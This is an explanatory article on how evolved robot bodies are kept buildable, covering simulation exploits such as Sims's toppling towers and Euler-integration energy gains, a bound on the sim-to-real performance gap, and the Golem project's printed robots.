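# Buildability constraints on evolved robot bodies

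## What makes an evolved robot body buildable?

Evolutionary robotics uses evolutionary algorithms, programs that breed candidate designs over many generations, to design robots. Some researchers evolve only the controller, the program or neural network that drives the motors, and have a human engineer design the body. Others also evolve the morphology, which is the robot's shape, parts, joints, materials and motor placement. Almost all of this evolution takes place in simulation, because a search goes through thousands of bodies and building them all would take too long.

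The practice of evolving robot bodies in simulation goes back to the virtual creatures that Karl Sims published in 1994, and in 2000 the Golem project turned a few evolved bodies into working machines. Many other groups have built evolved designs since, but only a tiny fraction of the bodies evolved in simulation have become physical robots. *Creating manufacturable blueprints for coarse-grained virtual robots* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the way people simulate bodies. A simulated creature usually consists of particles, springs or voxels (small cubes on a regular lattice), with no motors, batteries or wires. To build it, an expert has to reinterpret it as a machine, draw it in CAD software and work through several prototypes.

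The second and probably harder difficulty is that simulated physics is wrong in places, and an algorithm that keeps the highest-scoring designs will tend to keep those that benefit from the errors. A design whose simulated score depends on an error or omission in the simulated physics is a physics exploit. One response is to repair the simulator. Another is to limit evolution to bodies that a workshop can make, in the hope that this also excludes physically impossible designs.

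### The evolutionary loop

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes an evolutionary algorithm as replication, variation and selection inside a computer. The program copies a data structure, alters the copy at random, and lets the better-scoring copies leave more offspring. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* (Taylor and Massey) gives the settings for a complete example, a rebuild of Sims's system that ran on ordinary PCs in 1999 and early 2000. The rebuild is small enough to follow step by step.

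An encoding is the format in which the program stores a body. It affects buildability because the encoding and its rules fix the design space, the set of all bodies the program can produce. *Embodied Co-Design for Rapidly Evolving Agents* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of methods that design body and controller together, contrasts direct encodings, which list every length and joint position, with indirect ones, which store a compact recipe that the program expands into a body. Taylor and Massey used a nested directed graph that described body and controller together, and one piece of the graph could generate several copies of a limb. The parts were cylinders with rounded ends, with a maximum that was generally between four and ten per body.

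The program then builds a simulated body from each of 300 random genotypes (stored descriptions) and runs it for 10 to 50 simulated seconds, in water or on land. It gives each body a fitness score, which is used to select designs. Here the score rewards movement, and in most runs the program tracks the body by its centre of mass.

The best 60 genotypes then pass unchanged into the next generation. To fill each of the other 240 places, the program draws two creatures and picks the fitter one with 90% probability. It copies the chosen creature in 40% of cases and otherwise combines it with a member of the top 60. It then mutates each new genotype, making about two random changes. A run of 50 to 100 generations took four to eight hours on one PC.

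When distance was rewarded, some swimmers gave a single thrust and drifted to a halt, and other creatures began folded up and then unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any locomotion. Both tricks exploited the definition of the score rather than flaws in the simulated physics. A real machine could unfold in the same way and earn the same score, so neither better physics nor a rule about parts would have prevented it.

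Recent systems keep the same evolutionary loop but change its parts. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch*, evolved robots that grasp and turn objects, with up to five appendages and 25 joints. The genotype is a list of 32 numbers, a point on the surface of a sphere in 32 dimensions, and a neural network decodes it into a body one part at a time. Taylor and Massey mutated individual genotypes, but this algorithm samples them from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the samples that scored best. Each new body gets its own controller, which reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) produces from scratch before the algorithm scores the body. Wang and colleagues describe this as two nested searches, an inner one for the best controller of a given body and an outer one for the body that does best with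 its trained controller. The fitness score therefore measures the body and its controller together.

### The simulator and the reality gap

A physics simulator advances in small time steps. At each step it computes the forces from gravity, motors and contacts, finds the joint forces that hold the parts together, and updates every position and velocity. All of these calculations are approximate. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists common simplifications, including perfectly rigid parts, joints with no play, motors that respond instantly and batteries whose voltage never drops. Contact is among the worst sources of error, because real surfaces deform and switch between sticking and slipping, while simulators use contact at single points and a simplified law of friction. The time step also introduces error. Taylor and Massey generally used 0.05 seconds,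 and some of their creatures moved so violently that numerical errors accumulated and the body parts flew off in random directions.

The reality gap is the difference between how a design behaves in simulation and how it behaves when built. Evolutionary roboticists were using the term by 1995. That year, in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested whether careful measurement and a proper treatment of noise could make a simulation of a small two-wheeled robot good enough for evolving controllers.

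Aljalbout and colleagues define the reality gap more narrowly, as the difference between the simulated and real environments. They call the absolute difference between a controller's scores in the two environments the performance gap. This distinction is useful because a simulator that models collisions badly can still predict how a robot that never collides with anything will behave, so a poor simulator does not invalidate every design evolved in it.

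### Made, moving, and moving as predicted

Three claims about an evolved body are easy to confuse: that someone can build it, that it moves once built, and that it moves as it did in simulation.

A body is buildable if it can be made with a stated set of parts, materials and processes, so buildability depends on that set as well as on the body's shape. Guo, Li and colleagues ran 1,000 randomly sampled bodies through a program that tries to fit one particular motor, controller, battery and gauge of wire into each, and 67% passed. Many of those that failed had no room inside for the electronics, and some of them might have passed unchanged with smaller electronics. Simulators also often permit features that no set of parts could provide. In the simulations of *Bridging Language and Physics* (2026), a study in which a language model designs flexible robots, a tendon may run straight through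 the body parts between its two ends, whereas a real cable has to go around them.

A buildable body may still be unable to move. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) assesses the two separately before printing, with ten checks on design and assembly and six on mechanics and actuation. A gorilla-shaped robot designed by the language model GPT-5.6 Sol passed four of the design and assembly checks and none of the mechanics and actuation checks. GPT-6 Astra's version passed six and four, respectively, and the researchers corrected its remaining faults by hand before printing it. One design per model is thin evidence about the models, but the Sol result shows that a design can meet some assembly requirements while failing every check related to motion.

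*RoboBuilder* (Nehme, Nam and colleagues, 2026) shows that a robot can be buildable and still fail at its task. Its designers were AI coding agents, and a genetic algorithm served only as a baseline. The agents assembled robots from an inventory of real bricks, gears and motors to cross obstacles such as a wall, a gap or a rope. The researchers built and filmed the 15 initial designs that had passed in simulation, but none crossed the real course in 44 tries. Tyres slipped, joints pulled apart and gears lifted out of mesh. An agent then revised the simulator using bench measurements and the films, and 66% of the later designs that passed in the revised simulator crossed the real course.

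A robot can also work when built but perform worse than it did in simulation. The two-fingered machine of Guo, Zhang and colleagues turned objects at 3.66 radians per second in simulation and 1.39 when built. The real trials used objects that the controller had not encountered before, so the difference combines the reality gap with the difficulty of new objects. Guo, Li and colleagues built one evolved body, a three-legged walker, and report that its gait and forward speed matched the simulation "qualitatively", but they give no figure.

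Part of the shortfall arises before the robot moves, because the built robot never exactly matches its design. *Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots* (2026), which discusses a humanoid whose proportions came from numerical optimisation, attributes the differences to simplified geometry, an assumption of uniform density, and practical matters such as reused components, wiring, protective covers and tolerances.

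### Three ways to restrict the body

A fixed kit limits evolution to parts that already exist or that a printer can make reliably, such as straight bars or modules with their own motors and standard connectors. A lattice divides space into equal cells, and evolution chooses only what fills each one, such as a passive soft cube or a cube that swells and shrinks. Manufacturing rules leave the shape free, then test whether a motor fits at every joint, whether a wire can reach it, and whether a person can assemble the body.

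Researchers can enforce any of these constraints at several points in the loop, and Guo, Zhang and colleagues use three. While the network decodes a genotype, a grammar blocks any step that would leave the body's description incomplete or invalid. If the motors do not fit into the finished body, the program rejects the design. Where two segments would collide as a joint turns, the program carves material away, stopping before a segment loses too much volume or breaks in two. The carving happens before the simulated trial, and the model includes the motors' masses, so the simulated body is already close to the printed one. Wang and colleagues mention the gentler option of subtracting a penalty for manufacturing cost or complexity from the fitness. This discourages awkward bodies, but one with a high enough score will still get through.

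### What a restriction can and cannot remove

To make the comparison with simulator repair exact, let x be a design, including its controller. Let F_sim(x) be its score in simulation, F_real(x) its score when built, and B the set of designs that can be built with a stated list of parts, materials and processes. Search returns s, the design in B with the highest F_sim, or at least the highest it finds. The engineer would prefer b, the design in B with the highest F_real, but the search does not use F_real.

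Restricting B removes an exploit only if every design that uses the exploit lies outside B. If even one remains in B and its inflated score is the highest, the search returns it. Improving the simulator leaves B unchanged but changes F_sim for all designs. This usually makes predictions more accurate, though a correction that improves them for one robot may worsen them for another.

How much is at stake depends on the size of the errors. Suppose that F_sim and F_real differ by at most e for every design in B. Then

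F_real(s) ≥ F_sim(s) − e ≥ F_sim(b) − e ≥ F_real(b) − 2e.

The outer two steps use the limit on the error, and the middle one holds because s has the highest simulated score in B. So the robot the search returns is worse than the best buildable robot by at most 2e. Here e is the largest error in B. A low average error does not ensure a small gap between the two robots, because selection by F_sim favours designs whose simulated scores are too high.

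Both remedies are attempts to shrink e. Repair corrects the scores, while a restriction shrinks e, if at all, by leaving out the designs whose scores are most wrong. This tactic is also recognised outside body evolution. *Real World Morphological Evolution is Feasible* (2020) lists avoiding regions of the search space with a large reality gap among the options for evolving controllers. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend hardware with simple kinematics, and slow, quasi-static motion, in which every moment is close to a balanced pose and momentum plays no part. Those restrictions were chosen to reduce e, but a buildability rule has a different purpose. Whether a motor fits into a leg has no bearing on whether the simulator gets the friction under the foot right, so if B happens to exclude the badly simulated designs, that is partly luck. A restriction can also lower F_real(b) by excluding good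 robots along with bad ones.

A toy example illustrates all of this, using invented scores measured in centimetres travelled in 30 seconds. The kit that defines B contains rigid bars and motors but no flexible parts. The simulator wrongly lets limbs pass through each other and gives a vibrating foot far too much grip.

| Design | In B? | F_sim, original | F_sim, friction repaired | F_real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
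| Ghost: its legs swing through one another | No | 90 | 86 | None, as nobody can make it |
| Buzzer: two bars that vibrate along the floor | Yes | 70 | 8 | 5 |
| Springtail: pushes off with a flexible tail | No | 60 | 56 | 55 |
| Walker: three plain rigid legs | Yes | 40 | 37 | 35 |

With neither the restriction nor the friction repair, search returns Ghost, which cannot be built. The restriction alone excludes Ghost, and search returns Buzzer, which can be built but crawls only 5 cm. The repair alone eliminates Buzzer but leaves Ghost ranked first with 86. With both, search returns Walker, which covers 35 cm, and the largest error within B drops from 65 to 3.

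Springtail would have covered 55 cm, but to get that distance the engineer would have to drop the kit restriction and find a way to make flexible tails. The engineer would also have to know about the second fault, which lets limbs pass through each other, and repair it so that Ghost's legs jam and its score collapses. The kit excluded Ghost without anyone having to notice this fault, but it also excluded Springtail, which reduced the distance covered by 20 cm.

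## How have evolved bodies exploited simulated physics?

Many of the best-known exploits come from the creatures Karl Sims evolved in 1994. Each creature was a tree of rigid rectangular blocks connected by joints that could hinge, twist or swivel. Small networks of calculating units inside the blocks turned readings of joint angle, contact and light into forces on the joints. Sims bred the creatures to swim, walk, jump or follow a light. A reel of outtakes accompanying his film, *Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), shows some of the unexpected ways they cheated.

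The cheating had several causes, and the cause determines whether restricting the body could have prevented it. Some creatures scored well because the score rewarded the wrong thing, which is not a physics exploit. Others gained energy from errors in the simulator's arithmetic or collision handling. A design can also do well because the simulation omits a limit that real machines have, such as the strength of a motor or the load at which a bar snaps. Lehman and colleagues, who collected many of these stories from the researchers involved, separate badly specified scores from software bugs. Missing limits need a third category, because a simulator without bugs can still lack them.

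### Towers that fell over

When Sims first evolved creatures to travel over land, their score was their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, the creatures became tall and rigid and fell over, and some added a somersault to get further. Height helped because a uniform pole of height H that topples about its foot and ends up flat moves its centre of mass sideways by H/2. Over ten seconds that is an average speed of H/20, so a 10-metre pole scores 0.5 metres per second without using a motor, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much.

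A real pole would fall in the same way, so a more accurate simulator would have ranked these creatures just as highly. Sims instead changed the trial by running each simulation with friction and motors switched off until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable minimum height, and only then starting to measure. In a later experiment, where two creatures competed for a cube, he also made both start behind a slanting plane. Taller creatures had to start further back, so they could still compete but were at a disadvantage.

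*Genetic Robots*, a hobbyist's account of a similar project, describes the same first result, a tall stick falling over. More detailed goals only led to other kinds of cheating. The account recommends ignoring the first part of each creature's life, much as Sims did, and varying gravity between generations so that no design can depend on one value.

Peter Krčah's jumping creatures show that a corrected score can also be exploited. Krčah used a different simulator and at first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the resulting creatures were about 15 cm tall and jumped about 7 cm, but some runs produced a tall tower that never moved. If a creature's centre of gravity is halfway up its body, the jumpers scored about 14.5 cm, and a motionless 30 cm tower would have scored 15 cm.

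Krčah then scored the height reached by the block that started lowest. Some creatures now appeared to jump nearly ten times as high. These were long thin poles with a few large blocks at the top. The pole kicked its foot off the ground, the heavy end fell, and the foot swung up as the body turned over. The height came from the length of the pole, as it had with the tower.

Sims also scored jumping by the height of the lowest part. If the program identifies the lowest part anew at every moment, the somersault scores low, because the head is near the floor while the foot is high. A small change in the definition would therefore have removed this trick without changing the body or the physics. Whether a real pole could somersault like this is a separate question. *Towards Efficient Evolutionary Design of Autonomous Robots* (Krčah, 2008) still listed the construction of evolved robots as future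 work.

### Energy from the time step

Some of Sims's swimmers exploited errors in the simulated physics. His first simulator used Euler's method, the simplest way to advance a simulation, which treats velocity and force as constant throughout each time step. Lehman and colleagues report that this worked well for ordinary motion, but that some creatures twitched small body parts so fast that the errors added up. The errors gave these creatures extra energy, which drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

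The gain is easy to calculate for a small part that swings about its joint like a weight on a spring. Let x be its displacement, v its velocity and ω its angular frequency, so that its acceleration is −ω²x. With a time step of length h, Euler's method computes

x_new = x + hv

v_new = v − hω²x

The energy per unit of mass is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). When the new values go into this formula, the terms containing xv cancel, leaving

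E_new = (1 + h²ω²)E.

A real frictionless oscillator would keep its energy, E, constant. Euler's method multiplies E by a number greater than 1 at every step, whatever the part's position, and the excess over 1 grows with the square of the frequency.

Suppose the time step h is 0.01 seconds. A limb that swings once every two seconds gains about 0.1% in energy per step, or 10% in a second, which could easily go unnoticed. A part that swings five times a second gains almost 10% per step, so its energy grows roughly 12,000-fold in one second. In simulated water, drag removes some of this energy, so the growth would level off, but the part would still push on the water with energy that no motor had supplied.

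Some remedies need little extra computation. If the program updates the velocity first and then uses it to update the position, the runaway growth stops as long as hω is below 2. The classical fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, which samples the forces four times within each step, loses only about 0.1% of the energy of the same fast swing in one second. Sims's published system used a related method that also estimates its error and adjusts the step size accordingly. It typically took one to five steps per thirtieth of a second.

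Sims's jumpers exploited a fault in the collision code. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own parts together in a certain way, the error threw it into the air. Sims patched this too, and concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any failure to conserve energy, even one caused by rounding errors.

Fixing one error in a simulator may only expose another. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who used evolution to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The best-scoring arrangement had every atom at the same point in space. The physicists patched their model to forbid this, but the next run produced results that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

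Taylor and Massey used a commercial general-purpose physics engine and tried to limit the forces on the joints, yet some of their creatures still flew apart. They therefore stopped any trial in which a creature had flown apart or the number of warnings from the engine passed a threshold. These checks catch a simulation that is breaking down, but a creature could still pass if it gained a little energy at every step without setting off a warning.

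Another safeguard is to limit how often the controller can change its commands. *Investigating Premature Convergence in Co-optimization of Morphology and Control* (2024) evolved two-dimensional soft robots whose controllers could issue a new command only on every fifth time step. The simulator repeated the old command in between, to limit fast motions that might make the simulation unstable. The fastest cycle a controller can command therefore takes ten time steps instead of two, but the springs that make up the body can still vibrate faster than that on their own.

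### Voxel robots that sank into the floor

In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved soft robots on a 10 × 10 × 10 lattice. Each cell was empty or filled with one of four materials. Two of these swelled and shrank in opposite rhythm, and the other two were passive, one soft and one stiff. In the basic version, a robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten cycles of swelling and shrinking.

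Lehman and colleagues report that evolved robots exploited a shortcut for saving computer time. The simulator set the length of its time step by the number of cells in the robot. It treated robots with many cells as less stable and simulated them in smaller steps. Evolution then produced robots with only a few cells, which were simulated in large steps. During a large step, the lowest cells could pass into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then applied an upward force to push them out. This force added energy that had not come from the robot's own materials, and the robot used it to vibrate and drift swiftly across the floor.

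The energy error when a cell hits the floor depends strongly on the step length, h. Suppose that an idealised floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness k, and that a cell of mass m is just above it and moving down at speed v when the program checks for contact. At the next check, the cell is at a depth of hv. It still has its full kinetic energy, ½mv², because nothing has slowed it down, but the compressed floor spring now holds an additional ½k(hv)² that the simulation has created. The ratio of this added energy to the kinetic energy is kh²/m, so doubling the step quadruples it. This is the worst case, since a cell that starts the step higher up ends it less deep in the floor. The ratio equals h²ω², the same quantity as in the Euler calculation, with ω now the frequency at which the cell would bounce on the floor spring.

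*Scalable sim-to-real transfer of soft robot designs* (2019) simulated cells one centimetre wide with a time step of 0.000453 seconds. A cell falling at one metre per second moves less than half a millimetre in that time. It would move five centimetres, five times its own width, in the 0.05-second step that Taylor and Massey used for their rigid creatures.

The researchers made three changes to the voxel system. They increased the damping when a robot touched the ground, so that the contact absorbed more energy. They changed how the time step was calculated so that cells sank less deeply. They also raised the minimum size of a robot. The first two changes repair the simulator, and the third restricts the body. The researchers used them together, and the anecdote includes no result for either approach alone, so it cannot be used to compare the two.

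The minimum size works indirectly, by excluding the smallest robots, which get the longest steps and sink furthest under the original rule. The flaw in the floor contact remains, and the smallest robot still allowed can exploit it most. The minimum also excludes every real robot below that size, including any that would have moved well.

The choice of score can increase the reward for exploiting such a fault. In one experiment, Cheney and colleagues penalized extra weight by multiplying the distance travelled by 1 − n/1000, where n is the number of cells. A robot with 400 cells kept 60% of its distance, and one with 20 cells would have kept 98%. In a simulator with the faulty rule for time steps, this penalty would also have favoured the small bodies that could exploit the floor.

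### Limits that the simulation leaves out

None of the creatures described so far won purely because a limit was missing, and Sims did include one of the most important limits, on joint strength. He made each joint's maximum strength proportional to the largest cross-sectional area of the two blocks it connected. Weight depends on volume, so doubling a creature's length, width and height made it eight times as heavy but only four times as strong. Large creatures were therefore weak for their weight, as large animals are.

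However, this limit allowed some very fast movements. A small flipper on a large trunk could have a joint whose strength came from the trunk's cross-section, so halving every dimension of the flipper would cut its mass to an eighth without weakening the joint. If the limit was already in place when the twitching swimmers evolved, it would have done little to stop them, because a strong joint can oscillate a light part quickly. The limit also applied to force but not speed, whereas a real motor delivers less torque as it turns faster. Sims's blocks were also rigid, so a tall tower could hit the ground without breaking.

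Later researchers added limits of this kind when they were designing for real machines. Howard, Lowe and Geles (2020) searched for walking robots about two metres tall in *Diversity-based Design Assist for Large Legged Robots*, and modified their simulation to account for motor torque and weight. The relation between area and volume matters a great deal at that size, and a search that left it out could produce legs too heavy for any available motor to lift.

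A missing limit can also let the search exploit a numerical error. In a 1997 experiment described by Lehman and colleagues, Robert Feldt evolved programs to control a cable that brings aircraft to a stop when they land on a ship. The highest-scoring programs created a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero and the simulation recorded a perfectly gentle landing. A realistic limit on the braking force might have prevented the overflow, even if nobody had known about the error.

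In other cases the simulated physics is correct but the design is impractically large. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as two earlier families of designs, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. A limit on lens thickness would have excluded this design, which no refinement of the optical model would have done.

### Which body restrictions would have helped?

For most of these exploits, there is a restriction on the body that would have prevented the exploit or removed its advantage. A rule meant only to ensure that a workshop can make the body might or might not have had the same effect.

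| Exploit | Cause | Body restriction that would help | Would a buildability rule do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling tower, motionless tower, somersaulting pole | Badly chosen score | A maximum height | Only by chance, since towers are easy to build |
| Swimmer that twitches small parts | Integration error | A minimum weight for moving parts | Perhaps, if each part must carry its own motor |
| Jumper that knocks its corners together | Collision error | Rounded parts, or joints that keep parts apart | Unlikely, since real blocks have corners |
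| Vibrating robot with few cells | Long time step and undetected contact | A minimum number of cells | No, since small robots are usually easier to make |
| Joint stronger than any motor | Missing limit | Only listed motors | Only if the simulator uses the motor's real torque |
| Bar that never snaps | Missing limit | A minimum thickness for its length | Often, if the rule covers strength as well as assembly |

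A maximum height reduces the reward for falling but does not remove it. With a limit of half a metre, the best toppling pole would average 2.5 centimetres per second over a ten-second trial. Almost any competent walker would beat that, but the first generations may not contain one. Taylor and Massey had this problem with swimmers that gave one push and then drifted. Once such creatures had taken over a population, it often failed to evolve anything better.

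Of these exploits, the twitching swimmer is the one a buildability rule is most likely to remove. For a given joint stiffness, the energy that Euler's method adds per step is inversely proportional to the moving part's rotational inertia. If putting a motor inside the part quadruples the part's inertia, the energy gain per step falls to a quarter. The added inertia would help only where the motor moves with the part. If a motor in the trunk drives a light flipper, the flipper stays as light as before, and the robot is just as buildable.

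Taylor and Massey restricted body parts to round-ended cylinders because their program could check these for collisions much more efficiently than blocks. The restriction also ruled out the jumpers' trick in the form that Sims saw, since rounded parts have no corners to knock together. It does not prevent integration errors, however.

Requiring every joint to fit a particular motor excludes joints that are too small for it, but a simulated joint can still produce more torque than the real motor unless the model includes the motor's limits. The requirement makes those limits easier to model, because there is one real motor to measure instead of a hypothetical motor for every possible joint.

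Evolution can exploit bugs in simulated physics even when a robot's body cannot change. In the video game NERO, evolution trained the controllers of robot soldiers with fixed bodies. Players placed walls around the robots to teach them to find a way round. Lehman and colleagues recount that the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that carried them straight up the walls, because of a little-known bug in the commercial game engine. The developers had to fix the bug before the robots walked around the walls.

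Buildability constraints alone would not have excluded the voxel robots' exploit, because someone building the robots would have had no reason to require a minimum size. The minimum size worked against the exploit because the researchers had already seen the small robots vibrating and knew why.

Sims's rules about bodies also had little to do with manufacture. He gave a score of zero to creatures with more than a set number of parts, and to those whose parts still overlapped after a short simulation had tried to push them apart. He allowed connected blocks to overlap near their joint, which solid blocks cannot do. For future work, however, he suggested an encoding that could describe only buildable robots. He hoped that those that performed best in simulation would also perform well in reality.

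## How did the Golem project turn evolved bodies into working machines?

*Automatic design and manufacture of robotic lifeforms* (Lipson and Pollack, 2000) described an encoding that could represent only buildable robots, six years after Sims suggested the idea. Lipson and Pollack's program, Golem (Genetically Organized Lifelike Electro Mechanics), evolved crawling robots out of plastic bars and motors, and a 3D printer then made three of them. To Lipson and Pollack's knowledge, nobody had connected artificial evolution to an automatic manufacturing process before. Their laboratory at Brandeis University had already evolved static LEGO structures, but people had to assemble them.

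### A kit of small parts

Golem's parts were bars, ball-and-socket joints, artificial neurons and linear actuators (motors that lengthen or shorten a bar). Lipson and Pollack deliberately chose small parts. Earlier systems, including Sims's, had used larger components or allowed only tree-shaped bodies. Lipson and Pollack thought these restrictions helped evolution reach acceptable designs sooner but excluded some possible designs, and that the remaining range of designs was still defined without considering manufacture.

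Bars with free joints at their ends can form stiff frames or moving ones. A triangle of three bars is rigid, but a square of four can fold flat. In three dimensions, a frame with V joints needs at least 3V − 6 bars to be rigid. A tetrahedron has four joints and six bars, the minimum. If an actuator replaces one of the six, the frame becomes a pair of triangles that fold like a hinge about the edge opposite the actuator. A small change to a design can therefore turn a stiff frame into a limb without a special hinge part.

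The genotype was a direct encoding, a string of numbers with four kinds of entry. A joint had three coordinates. A bar had the numbers of the two joints it connected, a relaxed length and a stiffness. A neuron had a threshold and a coefficient for its connection to each neuron in the network. An actuator had the number of a bar, the number of the neuron that controlled it, and the range over which the bar's length could vary. No combination of these entries could describe a solid block, a curved shell or a rubber foot.

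The neurons could connect in loops, which allowed a network to produce a rhythm. For example, a neuron that strongly inhibits itself can alternate between high and low output, making an attached actuator move in and out. The robots had no sensors, so a network could not adjust its pattern of movement in response to the floor.

### Evolution from nothing

Each run began with 200 robots that had no bars and no neurons. A robot's fitness was the net distance its centre of mass moved over 12 cycles of its neural network.

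Golem replaced one robot at a time instead of breeding a whole generation. It picked a parent with a probability proportional to fitness, mutated a copy, scored the copy in simulation and put it in the place of a randomly chosen robot. Selecting by rank gave equivalent results. The mutations had these probabilities:

| Change to the copy | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slightly alter the length of a bar or the weight of a connection between neurons | 0.1 |
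| Add or remove a small dangling bar or an unconnected neuron | 0.01 |
| Split a joint in two and add a small bar, or split a bar in two and add a joint | 0.03 |
| Attach a neuron to a bar, or detach it | 0.03 |

With these probabilities alone, most copies would have been identical to their parents, so the program made at least one change to each copy.

A run lasted 300 to 600 generations, or about 100,000 simulated trials. Typically nothing moved for several tens of generations, because a network with a varying output had to form and connect to a bar before any robot could crawl. When Lipson and Pollack ran the program on 16 processors, they noticed a bias towards simple bodies, which reproduced more often because their trials finished sooner, not because of their fitness scores.

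The evolved machines typically had around 20 building blocks, some redundant. A few were symmetrical, although nothing in the program rewarded symmetry. Lipson and Pollack suggest that a symmetrical robot is more likely to travel in a straight line, which increases its net distance. They also found that changing the bar lengths of successful designs did not greatly impair their movement. This tolerance should have helped when the robots were printed, since no printed bar is exactly as long as designed.

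### A simulator without momentum

Golem's simulator assumed quasi-static motion, so it treated every frame as a pose in which all the forces balanced. Unlike an ordinary physics engine, it did not model velocities. The neural network set new lengths for the actuators, changing them by no more than 1 cm at a time, and the simulator then searched for a new balanced pose.

The search minimised an energy with three parts, which came from the elasticity of the bars, from gravity, and from any overlap between solid parts. Lipson and Pollack describe these in words. The simplest formula that fits their description is

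U = Σ ½k(ℓ − L)² + Σ mgz + P.

The first sum runs over the bars, where k is a bar's stiffness, ℓ its current length and L its length with no load. The second sum runs over the masses m at heights z, where g is the strength of gravity. P is a penalty that grows as bars sink into one another or into the floor. In a procedure called relaxation, the program moves each joint a little in the direction that lowers U, recalculates U and repeats. Force is the downhill slope of energy, so the forces balance where the slope is zero.

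A simple example is a weight of mass m resting on an upright elastic bar with stiffness k and unloaded length L. When the weight is at height z, the energy is U = ½k(z − L)² + mgz, and its slope is k(z − L) + mg. The slope is zero at z = L − mg/k, the height at which the compressed bar supports the weight. If each repetition moves the weight by −a times the slope, its distance from that height is multiplied by 1 − ak. With ak = ½, the distance halves each time, and about a thousandth of it remains after ten repetitions.

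Relaxation avoids the runaway energy growth of Euler's method. Each repetition lowers the energy if the steps are small enough, and the model has no velocities in which excess energy could build up. A simulated limb that twitches back and forth is at rest at the end of each twitch. Relaxation also handles difficult cases such as a loosely dangling bar or a shallow frame that snaps through to the other side under load.

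Lipson and Pollack gave the simulated bars their true diameters and the properties of the printing plastic, which limited the bars' strength in the model. The modulus of elasticity, which measures stiffness, was 0.896 gigapascals, the density was 1,000 kilograms per cubic metre, and the yield stress, at which the plastic deforms permanently, was 19 megapascals. Dividing the yield stress by the modulus gives a stretch of about 2%, so a 10 cm bar can stretch by roughly 2 mm before it is damaged.

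The simulator also included static friction and random noise. The noise toppled unstable poses, like that of a pencil balanced on its point, which relaxation alone would have left standing. Lipson and Pollack also hoped that it would bridge the reality gap, as Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey had proposed for controllers. Noise penalises gaits that work only under exact conditions. It helps much less with a consistent error, such as a simulated floor with too much grip, because the disturbances vary around the wrong value.

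Whether a real robot moves quasi-statically depends on how fast its builders run it. Suppose part of a robot swings 5 mm to either side of its middle position. At one swing every two seconds, its peak acceleration is about 0.5% of gravity, and ignoring momentum causes little error. At five swings per second, it is about 50%, enough to throw the part about or make a foot slide. Golem's simulation fixed the order of the poses but not their speed, so the builders could keep the motion nearly quasi-static by driving the motors slowly. The method cannot represent jumping, but Taylor and Massey judged it efficient and adequate for low-momentum movement such as crawling.

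### From lines to plastic

The genotype stored a body as points and lines. A program turned these into a solid computer model by combining ready-made models of a bar, a ball joint and an actuator, following the evolved layout and leaving spaces for the motors. The printer then built the robot in layers of melted plastic, with each ball already inside its socket, so the body needed no assembly. Thin plastic supports held the moving parts in place during printing and broke away the first time the robot moved. The three robots took 22, 12 and 18 hours to print.

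A person snapped standard stepper motors, which turn in fixed increments, into each body, and a microcontroller ran the evolved network. According to Taylor and Massey, the power supply and the computer that ran the controller were separate from the robot. This made the bodies much easier to build because they only had to hold their motors.

According to Lipson and Pollack, the only manual work was fitting the motors and specifying in the simulation what could be manufactured. The second task included designing the joint, the actuator mount and the program that placed them. People did this once for all the robots, before evolution began.

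### Three robots on a tabletop

The robot called Tetrahedron moved like a hinge and advanced by pushing its central bar against the floor. Arrow was symmetrical, with seven neurons driving three actuators. Its two side limbs pushed while its central body retracted, then the movements reversed. Pusher moved in a ratcheting motion as an actuator pressed down on the floor from its raised body. It also dragged a few redundant bars, which may have kept it stable.

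Lipson and Pollack compared the net distance each robot covered in 12 cycles. They had built all three smaller than designed, so they also scaled the real distances up to the designed size.

| Robot | Simulated (cm) | Built, corrected for scale (cm) | Built, uncorrected (cm) | Share kept, corrected | Share kept, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 38.5 | 38.4 | 35 | 99.7% | 91% |
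| Arrow | 59.6 | 22.5 | 18 | 38% | 30% |
| Pusher | 85.1 | 23.4 | 15 | 27% | 18% |

The two sets of real distances imply that Tetrahedron was built at about 91% of its designed size, Arrow at 80% and Pusher at 64%. Correcting the distances for size is reasonable for slow crawlers, because if all bars and strokes shrink by the same factor, so does each step. The correction is approximate because standard motors do not shrink with the design and a smaller frame sags less in proportion to its size.

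The better a robot scored in simulation, the smaller the share of its simulated distance it covered in reality. Pusher went more than twice as far as Tetrahedron in simulation, but on the table it covered 15 cm to Tetrahedron's 35 before correction. The uncorrected distances rank the three robots in the reverse of their simulated order. With the correction, Pusher finishes 0.9 cm ahead of Arrow, but the uncorrected distances are in whole centimetres, and rounding alone could account for that lead. Tetrahedron's match with the simulation is also less precise than it looks, because a rounding error of half a centimetre in the 35 would change the corrected distance by about 0.5 cm, five times the reported difference from the simulation.

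A search that returned the robot with the highest simulated score would have chosen Pusher, which travelled 15 cm less than Tetrahedron even with the correction. The chosen robot can be worse than the best buildable one by at most twice the largest error. The largest error among the three robots is 61.7 cm, so this bound is at least 123 cm. None of the three travelled that far, so the bound isn't useful here.

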